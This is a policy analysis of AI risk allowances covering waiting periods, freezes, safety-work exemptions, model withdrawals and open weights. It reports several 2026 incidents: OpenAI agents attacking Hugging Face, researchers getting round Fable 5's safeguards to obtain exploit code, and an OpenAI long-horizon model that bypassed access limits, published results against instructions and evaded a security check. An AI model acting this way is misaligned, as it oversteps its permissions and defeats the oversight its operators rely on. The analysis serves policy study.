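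The table shows the most each wait could add to the time between one model and the next, assuming research makes no progress during the wait.

| Wait | If a new model would otherwise take six months | If a new model would otherwise take one month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8 percent longer | 47 percent longer |
| 60 days | 33 percent longer | 3 times as long |
| 90 days | 50 percent longer | 4 times as long |
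| Nine months | 2.5 times as long | 10 times as long |

A given wait has more effect when AI is advancing quickly. According to the project, this is an advantage of the rule, because fast progress is more dangerous. The rule is meant to win over people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, too, since they would expect the rule to be a small burden. The wait also delays the moment when a model could sabotage research, and it probably means that the public gets to use a model before the company's own researchers do, which gives society more time to respond.

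The delays would be much shorter than the table suggests, because researchers would keep using older models during the wait. If AI help roughly doubles the pace of progress, losing all of it for 14 days would set progress back about seven days, and the older models would make up some of that. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay.

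Even a long waiting period doesn't freeze capabilities, because the limit keeps rising. Under the nine-month rule, today's best model becomes a legal research tool nine months from now, and a better one follows it. A fixed cap on the capability of research models, which the project mentions, would avoid this problem, but people would still be doing research. By METR's figure, a ban on all AI help would leave Anthropic's progress at slightly more than half its present speed. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes its sharp acceleration in pretraining during 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

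Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow progress, and he does not claim that it is a freeze. He wrote in September that "progress will still seem fast". The wait is meant to keep each new model from being used immediately to develop the next, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. That may be sensible policy before a risk allowance runs out, but after that even slower progress would add risk beyond the allowance.

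Waiting periods also have loopholes. Auditors have to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research, which is easy when the model designs a training run but much harder when it fixes a bug in software that the product and research teams share. Any exemption for safety work adds more hard cases. The rule also needs to cover improvements made after a model's training has "finished". If later fine-tuning doesn't restart the waiting period, a company could wait out the nine months and then fine-tune the model with the newest methods.

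### A frozen model that keeps getting better

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a model more capable without new pretraining. A company that obeys a strict freeze and leaves its model's weights (the numbers inside it) unchanged can still let the model reason for longer, so that it tries more approaches and checks its answers before it replies.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has measured the effect by running the same model at different levels of reasoning effort and scoring each on its Intelligence Index. *OpenAI:モデルの知能、性能、料金*, an earlier listing from the company, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 56 at the "high" setting, 58 at "xhigh" and 59 at "max". The older GPT-5.5 scored 55 at "xhigh". Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh" therefore gained three points, the same as raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from "high" to "max" without changing the model.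 A perplexity limit would not have registered any change from the longer reasoning.

The gains from higher effort settings taper off. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI*, a newer listing, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 60 at "high" and 62 at both "xhigh" and "max". A regulator could also account for these settings by testing every model at its highest effort when fixing C*. That would work until the company or a customer found a way to make the model reason even longer.

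Better tools can have a larger effect on long tasks. Suppose a model must get 20 steps in a row right and succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. It will finish the task 36 percent of the time. If a program tests its work and lets it correct half of its mistakes, each step will succeed 97.5 percent of the time, and the model will finish the task 60 percent of the time. As this hypothetical example shows, ordinary software can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, without any change to the model.

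Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights, so a freeze could ban them. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that a freeze that allowed them would be very weak. But developers also use these methods to correct dangerous behaviour in deployed models, and a ban would stop that too.

The tightest workable freeze would probably combine several of these rules. Companies would do no frontier pretraining, outsiders would approve any further training of existing models, and auditors would regularly retest each model with the best tools and the longest reasoning available. If a system scored above C*, the company would have to limit its reasoning or remove some of its tools. A company can do this on its own servers, but it has much less control over what customers build around its models, and none over models with public weights, which anyone can download and fine-tune.

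Capabilities would still increase somewhat, and the running total has to include the added risk. In the earlier illustration, existing models with a steady hazard of 0.2 percent a month added 0.024 to the cumulative hazard in a year. If better tools and longer reasoning raised that rate by 5 percent each month, then even without any new models, the yearly addition would be about 0.032, a third more.

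## Allowing only work that lowers risk

A strict freeze would stop developers from retraining a deployed model to remove a dangerous fault. A halting rule could avoid this by allowing only net-risk-reducing activity once the allowance runs out, meaning work expected to remove more catastrophic risk than it adds.

### Google's error budget

The clearest working precedent is the error budget, which Google's reliability engineers use to decide when an online service may change. The budget is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target permits. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, describes a service with a 99.9 percent target. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail on 1,000 of them.

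If the service has failed more often than its target allows over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within the target. The policy exempts security fixes and fixes for bugs so serious that engineers drop everything else to work on them. Halting changes helps because they account for roughly 70 percent of outages, according to Thurgood.

Under the policy, a team whose own bug or procedural error used up the budget must work on reliability. It may keep working on new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, or another team's service, if that team has already frozen its releases. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

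*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a looser Google policy, under which an exhausted budget does not always block releases. In one scenario, a faulty update to another service makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That uses up 70 percent of a 30-day budget, and the usual background errors use up the rest. But engineers quickly find and reverse the faulty update, so releases continue.

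Another of their scenarios is more worrying as a model for AI. A team wrongly concludes that slow code is causing a rise in errors. Releases stop, and the developers spend weeks on fixes that make the service noticeably more efficient but leave the error rate high. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* would allow only urgent security fixes and fixes for a cause of the errors, but these developers believe they are fixing the cause.

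An AI developer could make the same mistake with safety research that turns out mainly to improve capability. Google's engineers could see from the error count that their fixes had failed. Nobody can count AI takeovers that way, so someone has to judge whether the work will lower risk before it starts.

Pressure to grant exemptions would also be greater than under Google's error budget, because an exhausted risk allowance does not recover with time. Google's budget recovers as old errors drop out of the four-week window, and Google Cloud (2018) still concedes that freezing a service for a month after one bad day may not be acceptable.

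### The test and its baseline

A project passes if the later hazard it removes is greater than the cumulative hazard it adds, both measured against a stated baseline. The running total never falls, so even a project that passes adds to the overshoot at first. Afterwards, the total grows more slowly than it would have without the project. In the earlier illustration, existing models added about 2.4 percentage points of risk in the year after a stop. A project that adds 0.1 point and removes 0.3 during that year would reduce the increase to about 2.2 points.

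Whether a release lowers risk can depend on the baseline. Suppose a company wants to release a model that carries 0.3 points of risk a year. The model it replaces carries 0.5, and customers who could get neither would use a rival's model that carries 0.6. These invented figures exclude the risk of building the new model.

| Baseline | Risk without the release | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
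| Nobody deploys a model | 0 | Adds 0.3 |
| The old model stays in use | 0.5 | Removes 0.2 |
| Customers use the rival's model | 0.6 | Removes 0.3 |

The old model is a fair baseline only if the company withdraws it. If both models stay in use, the release adds 0.3 points. The comparison also leaves out the option of withdrawing the old model and releasing nothing, which would remove 0.5 points unless customers moved to the rival.

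Companies will probably prefer the rival baseline. Amodei uses a version of it when he writes that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. But rivals' plans depend partly on what the company does. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If three companies each release a 0.3-point model because customers would otherwise choose something worse, all three pass the test and the sector takes on 0.9 points after its allowance has run out.

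A shared allowance makes this baseline mostly irrelevant, because the rivals have to halt too. The sensible baseline is a world in which everyone obeys the halt and nobody does the proposed work. Developers outside the agreement complicate this, but an independent assessor should forecast what they will do, since the applicant gains from a pessimistic forecast.

### When the estimates may be wrong

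Suppose, for illustration, that a model which finds software flaws so that owners can repair them adds 0.1 points of risk, because attackers might steal it or it might misuse its skills, and removes 0.3 points. The expected result is a net reduction of 0.2 points. Suppose also that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

| Risk added | Risk removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|
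| 0.03 | 0.9 | −0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 |

In the worst case, the project increases risk by as much as it was originally estimated to reduce it. If every project had to pass in the worst case, its estimated benefit would have to be more than nine times its estimated harm, because the harm could be three times larger than estimated and the benefit three times smaller. With errors of up to a factor of two, the estimated benefit would have to be more than four times the estimated harm. Very little safety research could meet the stricter standard.

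The two errors may also be related. If the main uncertainty is how good the model is at finding flaws, a model that is better than expected is both more useful to its owners and more dangerous if stolen. The two figures then rise or fall together, as in the second and third rows, and the project reduces risk either way. The worst case requires a different kind of error, such as software owners being slower than expected to fix the flaws the model finds.

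A project's expected effect on risk is the more consistent test, because refusing a useful project also leaves the world with more catastrophic risk. If the four cases are equally likely, the project removes 0.33 points on average, so refusing it would be a mistake. But applicants will tend to choose favourable numbers. A margin of safety makes sense as a correction for that bias, and it could be smaller where independent assessors make the estimates.

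### Four difficult cases

Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend, but it can also make them more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at long tasks, including AI research. The test should count the hazard from that extra capability as added risk, even if another company uses it. Some alignment research would still pass. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports significant restraint but rejects the view that researchers should more or less give up on technical safety. It gives particular weight to making automated alignment researchers safe. Such projects are probably the hardest to approve, since a system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too.

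A defensive cyber tool lowers risk only if someone repairs the flaws it finds. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that searches its own systems can repair the flaws it finds, which makes its models harder to steal. If it released the same tool to the public, attackers could find flaws in other people's software before the owners had repaired them. The test might therefore permit internal use but forbid public release.

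Using AI to design vaccines could save millions of lives and still not qualify for an exemption if the allowance covers only loss of control over AI. If the allowance also covers AI-assisted bioterrorism, faster vaccine design lowers some of the counted risk, but a model that can design vaccines may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Much of this work needs no exemption, because scientists could keep using existing models under a freeze. The decision is harder for work that needs a new, more capable model.

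**A safer successor.** Suppose an existing model adds 0.2 points of risk a month and a successor would add 0.1, but training the successor adds 0.5 points at once. If the company withdraws the old model, five months of using the successor would offset the risk of training it. If the successor's monthly risk were only a tenth lower than the old model's, this would take 25 months. Gan's earlier equation would assign no step hazard to a successor that is no more capable. This seems to understate the risk, because a newly trained model can have faults that its predecessor lacked.

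This last case could exempt almost any training run from the rule if access to better models counts as a safety benefit. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety will involve, includes keeping up with capabilities among the necessary preparations, on the grounds that safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. That may well be true, but a developer would still need to name the risk that the new model will reduce and explain why existing models cannot do the job.

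### Telling safety work from capability work

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier findings that monitoring chips can verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither method reveals what the research is for. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because the company knows far more about its own work and most projects mix the two.

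The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from Gan's reference case, in which a company uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If an exhausted allowance moved all the capability compute to safety, safety research would have 11 times as much. The AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety share helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In proportion, a 55 percent share would help as much as another 11 percent, which is 22 percent of the original capability effort. Gan's model has diminishing returns to compute, and with the elasticity of one half that he uses as an example, capabilities would still advance at about 47 percent of their original speed. A ban on training more capable models would prevent companies from immediately using the capability discoveries that came from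 safety research, but those discoveries would add to the overhang.

The project tries to address this with its publication rule, which would require a company to share any capability gains with its competitors. A company could also meet its quota by donating compute to safety non-profits. But the publication rule weakens the incentive to do capability research less than the project suggests. If the law already requires a company to spend a quarter of its compute on published research, the company gives up nothing extra by choosing a capability experiment over a safety experiment. It gains no lasting lead, but it may still want a discovery that makes every company's models cheaper to run, especially if it can use it first.

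Publication also makes some safety research less useful. Researchers can best test a monitoring method on a company's newest model and production code, but the company will avoid using either if it then has to reveal how they work. Researchers might end up studying older or simpler systems whose faults differ from those of frontier models. The project would let researchers ask auditors, case by case, for permission to withhold more, while the auditors made sure that any capability progress was still published. That brings back part of the classification problem, although an auditor who can see the full records is better placed to solve it than an outside regulator.

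The project suggests keeping the research private as an alternative. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capability insights from it to frontier models, and the regulator would adjust the required share accordingly. This would probably produce more relevant research, but it relies on auditors to make the same judgement that publication was meant to avoid. After an allowance runs out, keeping research private also avoids sharing capability discoveries with every other developer. Other companies would still need the methods for making models safer, so the auditors would have to decide what to release.

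### What OpenAI and Anthropic exempted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide what safety work could continue during their pauses in 2026. OpenAI's August pause seems to have stopped some safety work at first. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI later assessed each workload before letting it resume and prioritised moving safety and alignment work into secured environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs continued so that researchers could study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards.

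During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had security criteria to meet, so the company could check whether the reassignments had achieved anything.

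Anthropic's November measures contain a more explicit exemption. The company must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, but during that time it may use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Small-scale internal research and development also continues while the company delays its next pretraining run.

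The 14-day exemption makes sense because researchers can't study a model without running it, but it also lets them use the model when they know least about it. Anthropic's clearance requirement limits that danger, but research still qualifies for the exemption based on its purpose. A project meant to improve safety could add more risk than it removes, and the reports don't describe any comparison of the risk added with the risk removed.

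Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls", and that these still seemed to be missing. His complaint also applies to exemptions for safety work, because moving staff to that work reduces risk only if they produce something that makes the models safer.

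### Who should have to prove it

The allowance has already run out when a developer asks for an exemption, which is a good reason to place the burden of proof on the developer. The developer also knows most about the model and can run the experiments that would settle a disagreement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI already accepts this burden for progress past capability thresholds. Amodei's proposal, at least as Mynavi News summarizes it, would let authorities block a model that poses unacceptable risks, which seems to leave more of the burden on authorities to show that a model is dangerous.

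Conservatives have an older argument for putting the burden on the innovator. Littlejohn, in *Society Is Not Software*, draws on Edmund Burke's view that it is much easier to break something than to put it back together. The argument is strong for a risk like loss of control, which nobody could reverse. It is less decisive for defensive work, because refusing to allow it could also lead to irreversible harm.

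Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes that companies keep developing AI freely but test each model thoroughly before wide release, as drug makers do. Once the risk allowance runs out, testing at release is too late to prevent step hazard.

One objection is that developers may meet the burden of proof only on paper. thezvi doubts anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Placing the burden on developers therefore achieves little unless independent reviewers can reject a weak case.

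A heavy burden of proof would also delay good work. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could deprive society of new cures and abundant robotic labour. Those benefits do not count in a test of catastrophic risk, but delays to safety work do. If the flaw-finding model would lower risk by 0.2 points on balance, rejecting it for lack of proof leaves risk 0.2 points higher than approving it would. Large companies could also afford to prepare applications that a small university group could not, although the group may be adding much less risk.

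Google's exceptions suggest a way to reduce these drawbacks. A regulator could approve some kinds of work in advance, such as repairing security flaws, restricting access to a model and monitoring what it does. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, but it probably adds very little catastrophic risk. The regulator could require a short review for experiments on existing models in secured environments. Anyone who wanted to train a new frontier model or give more people access to a dangerous one would have to make the full case first, stating the baseline and having outside assessors check the estimates.

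## Withdrawing models that are already deployed

Even if developers do only approved safety work after the allowance runs out, customers will keep using the models already on sale. The state hazard of those models keeps adding to the cumulative risk, so a strict reading of the allowance would require developers to withdraw them.

One premise of that argument is that withdrawing a model adds no risk of its own. It may add some, because defenders lose a tool and some users move to models with weaker safeguards. Withdrawal also breaks services that people depend on, which is a harm whether or not the risk of catastrophe changes.

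Suppose a deployed model adds 0.10 percentage points of catastrophic risk a month. Withdrawing it would remove that risk but add 0.03 points through the loss of its defensive uses, and another 0.16 if all its users moved to a freely downloadable rival with weaker safeguards. If a fifth of users move, withdrawal removes 0.10 points and adds 0.062, so total risk falls. If half move, it adds 0.11 and total risk rises. The effects balance when about 44 percent move. A strict allowance therefore requires a developer to withdraw a model only if doing so lowers total risk.

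The objection that users will move to other models is strong against withdrawals meant to prevent misuse, because criminals who lose one hacking tool have good reason to look for another. It is weaker for loss of control, where most of the danger probably comes from the most capable models. If a customer switches to an open model a year behind the frontier, that model may be less well protected against misuse, but it is also less able to take control. A shared allowance weakens the objection further because it also binds rivals.

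### From tighter filters to deletion

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to restrict a model after release, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expected developers to combine measures to suit the threat. They drew heavily on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues for the measures, and on how companies respond to cyberattacks for the procedure.

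Tightening filters is the mildest step. The company blocks dangerous outputs, such as malicious code or the genome of a virus, and users keep access to the rest of the service. Filters work best against misuse by outsiders and do little to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions while carrying out an innocent request.

A company can go further by limiting tools and customers. It can stop a model from browsing the web or calling other software, cap the number of requests per hour, or reserve the riskiest functions for customers it has checked. It can also cut off everyone except a list of approved users, such as emergency services. Such a list works only if the approved accounts are secure. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company withdraws its model even from approved customers because attackers might hack into their accounts.

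In a rollback, the company replaces the model with an older one. Customers still have a service, but some applications will fail, for instance if their prompts are too long for the older model. The older model may also have the same fault. In another hypothetical case, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users, and the company won't restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model could do the same.

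Suspending a model stops the state hazard of its use while the suspension lasts, but the weights still exist. Thieves could steal them, and the company could restart the model under commercial pressure. One option O'Brien and colleagues list is to forbid redeployment until independent reviewers approve it.

Deletion removes those remaining dangers if no copies have escaped, but it prevents researchers from studying what went wrong. If the company later wants a model with the same abilities, it must train another and take on new step hazard, so deletion makes most sense for a model that nobody expects to make safe.

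The later steps are disruptive because other businesses build on these models. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They want developers to agree on backup plans with safety-critical customers, which might use an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They also advise companies to write exceptions into their guarantees of continuous service, since a company that owes refunds for every hour offline will be tempted to restore a dangerous model too soon. This preparation is easier under a risk allowance than in an emergency because assessors can see the running total approach the limit, so companies could give customers months of notice.

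Since 2023, wider plans for AI security have adopted this menu of measures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) pairs it with thresholds for action and continuous monitoring. Companies have used several of the milder measures. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI tightened its internal controls, restricting network access and reducing its systems' standing privileges, according to Help Net Security. Governments can now also compel companies to act. The European Commission has a legal power to order withdrawal, and the United States used its export controls to bring about a suspension in June 2026.

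### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, powers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic.

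A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* reports, citing Axios, that the letter came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

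The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

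Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension removed almost none of the risk that prompted it, because an attacker could have used a model that stayed on sale. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. A government might reasonably worry that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would find a worse one.

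Nearly 150 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to reverse the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that it did harm because defenders use the best models to find flaws before attackers do, while attackers can turn to open or foreign models, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, feared that the suspension would set a precedent against defensive research with American models.

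This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many repairs the suspension delayed. Anthropic's own finding also weakens the complaint, because if weaker models could find the same flaws, defenders could have used those models, at least for routine work. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, also objected in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that most defenders could not get Mythos 5 anyway.

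The disruption is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that might still be calling the suspended models, including systems that automatically switch to the newest model. The European Union had secured access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation. Hindustan Times reports that the EU took the suspension as proof that Europe needs its own technology.

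Even so, this was close to the easiest case for a regulator. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The earlier shutdowns that O'Brien and colleagues discuss also came soon after release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. A model that hospitals and banks had relied on for two years would be much harder to withdraw.

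Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. This rollback of single requests is far less disruptive than a suspension. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often, and some users complained that the restored model was worse, including at basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

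The case also shows why companies have to build the milder tools in advance. The government wanted to restrict one group of customers, and Anthropic could not tell who belonged to it. A company that had already verified its customers could have obeyed the order without cutting off everybody else.

### OpenAI's suspension of an internal model

Internal use also adds state hazard. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model's persistence led it to look for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case, it bypassed limits on outside access and published its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only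 inside the company. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. During the suspension, the company built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity.

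OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the disclosure and had seen no serious evasion since. It gave no dates for the suspension, so its length is unknown. The replay is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI tested the new safeguards on the same kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Suspending an internal model affects far fewer people than withdrawing a public one. OpenAI could stop at once, without negotiating with customers or pushing them towards a competitor. Cancelling the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar advantage, since no customer relied on the model yet. But an internal suspension can interrupt safety research, and outsiders may not learn of it until the company chooses to tell them.

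### Open weights

None of these measures works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware, remove its filters and pass it on. The developer can delete only its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework.

Cloud companies could provide a partial substitute. Most large-scale AI use happens in their data centres, where they could detect a harmful deployment and shut it down. That would limit the scale of misuse, but it would not stop someone using their own chips or a data centre in a country that refused to cooperate.

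Releasing a model's weights is also hazardous because the open model can make closed ones more dangerous. In the hypothetical case where a company has to cut off even its approved customers, the attackers use a leaked model to develop ways around the filters on a stronger closed model.

A developer that publishes weights therefore commits the world to all of the model's future hazard on the day of release. Suppose a model starts with a hazard of 0.0005 (0.05 percentage points) a month, which halves every T months as defences improve and people move to other models. Its cumulative hazard over all future months is 0.0005 × T / ln 2. The table compares this total with the hazard in the first year and with the 10 percent allowance used earlier, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105.

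| How the hazard changes | Added in the first year | Added over the whole future | Share of the 10 percent allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.0043 | 0.0087 | 8 percent |
| Halves every two years | 0.0051 | 0.017 | 16 percent |
| Halves every five years | 0.0056 | 0.043 | 41 percent |
| Never falls | 0.0060 | No limit | All of it after 17.5 years |

A company that offered the same model only through its own servers and withdrew it after a year would add only the first year's risk. If the weights are open and the hazard halves every two years, the model adds another 0.012 after that year, and nobody can prevent it. A regulator who counted the risk from open models month by month would believe that this part of the allowance was still available when the developer had already committed it, so the whole amount has to count at release. If someone steals a closed model, the whole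 amount has to count on the day of the theft.

Under this rule, openly releasing a dangerous model would use up much of the risk allowance, but other models could still be released openly. A small model with almost no ability to cause a catastrophe would use almost none of the allowance. A model similar to existing open ones might also use little, because people who wanted to misuse it could already use the others.

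Assessors must forecast how a model's hazard will change over many years, which is difficult. In the table, the charge is five times as large with a five-year halving time as with a one-year halving time. The hazard could even rise for a while as people fine-tune the model and connect it to better tools. Assessors can correct the charge when they learn more, but this does not recall weights that have already been released.

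### Choosing what to withdraw first

Closed models leave developers and regulators with a choice of measures, which they could rank by the risk each removes per unit of disruption:

score = (R − A) / D

R is the monthly hazard that a measure removes, and A is the monthly hazard it adds because defences are lost and users move elsewhere. D is the disruption it causes, measured for example in user-days of lost service a month, with hospitals and other safety-critical users counted several times over. The figures below are invented, with risk in percentage points a month and disruption in arbitrary units.

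| Measure | Removes | Adds | Disruption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an internal research model | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Tighten the main public model's filters | 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 0.015 |
| Limit its tools to verified customers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.008 |
| Replace it with an older model | 0.08 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.004 |
| Suspend it without a replacement | 0.10 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.001 |
| Suspend a weak, cheap model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 10 | Below zero |

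Suspending the main model removes the most risk if side effects are ignored. When they are counted, suspension removes no more risk than replacing the model with an older one, and it causes four times the disruption. Suspending the weak model would be a mistake even if it caused no disruption, because its users would move to something worse.

Assessors would have to recalculate the scores after each step, because measures applied to the same model overlap. For example, once better filters are in place, a rollback has less risk left to remove. The company should bear the burden of proof for A, as with exemptions for safety work. If a model suddenly behaves in a way nobody understands, the company should suspend it before working out the scores.

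The ranking determines the order of the measures but not how many regulators should take. If the halting rule reserved part of the allowance for models that stay in use, regulators could work down the list until the expected remaining hazard fitted within the reserve. If it reserved nothing, they would have to continue until every remaining measure would add at least as much risk as it removed, however much disruption that caused.

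## Earning allowance back

On a strict reading of the allowance, a developer that has halted work or withdrawn its models can't start again, because the running total never falls. Climate policy also has a cumulative limit, and climate researchers have worked out in some detail how the world might exceed it for a while and then come back under it.

### The carbon budget

Global warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions, called the carbon budget. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 degrees Celsius.

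In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, estimated that people could emit another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, that allowance would last four years, and about 130 billion tonnes would be left at the start of 2027.

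Emissions will almost certainly not reach zero that quickly, so many plans for 1.5 degrees include an overshoot. The temperature passes the limit, then comes down once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. They might do this by growing forests, or by capturing the gas from the air and storing it underground. By the panel's figure, lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would take about 220 billion tonnes of net removal, or more than five years of current emissions.

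*Operationalizing the net-negative carbon economy* (Bednar, Obersteiner and colleagues, 2021) proposes making emitters pay for removal through "carbon removal obligations". An emitter who exceeds the carbon budget takes on a debt to remove the excess later. It pays interest until then, partly to cover the risk that it goes bankrupt before it has removed anything. In the paper's modelling, the interest made emitters cut emissions much faster in the near term and start removal earlier, at a gentler pace.

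Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) think people rely too much on reversing an overshoot. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, they warn that climate feedbacks could cause more warming than expected, so the planned carbon dioxide removal would fall short. Insuring against this would require the capacity to remove several hundred billion more tonnes, which may be impossible for technical, economic or environmental reasons. Even a successful reversal would not undo all the effects of an overshoot. Sea levels, for example, would stay higher. They still consider falling temperatures better than stable ones after an overshoot, but they would not count on temperatures falling.

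### Why past risk stays in the total

The carbon analogy does not extend to removal. Carbon dioxide emitted in March can still be taken out of the air in June, but a risk taken in March is over by then. If no catastrophe happened, there is nothing left to remove, and later safety work cannot change how likely one was.

Safety work can only lower future hazard. Suppose a sector has used up its 10 percent allowance and then halves its hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a month. Another year of development would add 0.06 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.12, but the total would still rise from 0.105 to 0.165, a probability of about 15 percent. The term "earning back" is therefore misleading. A sector that resumes has received a new allowance, on the grounds that each month of development now uses less of it.

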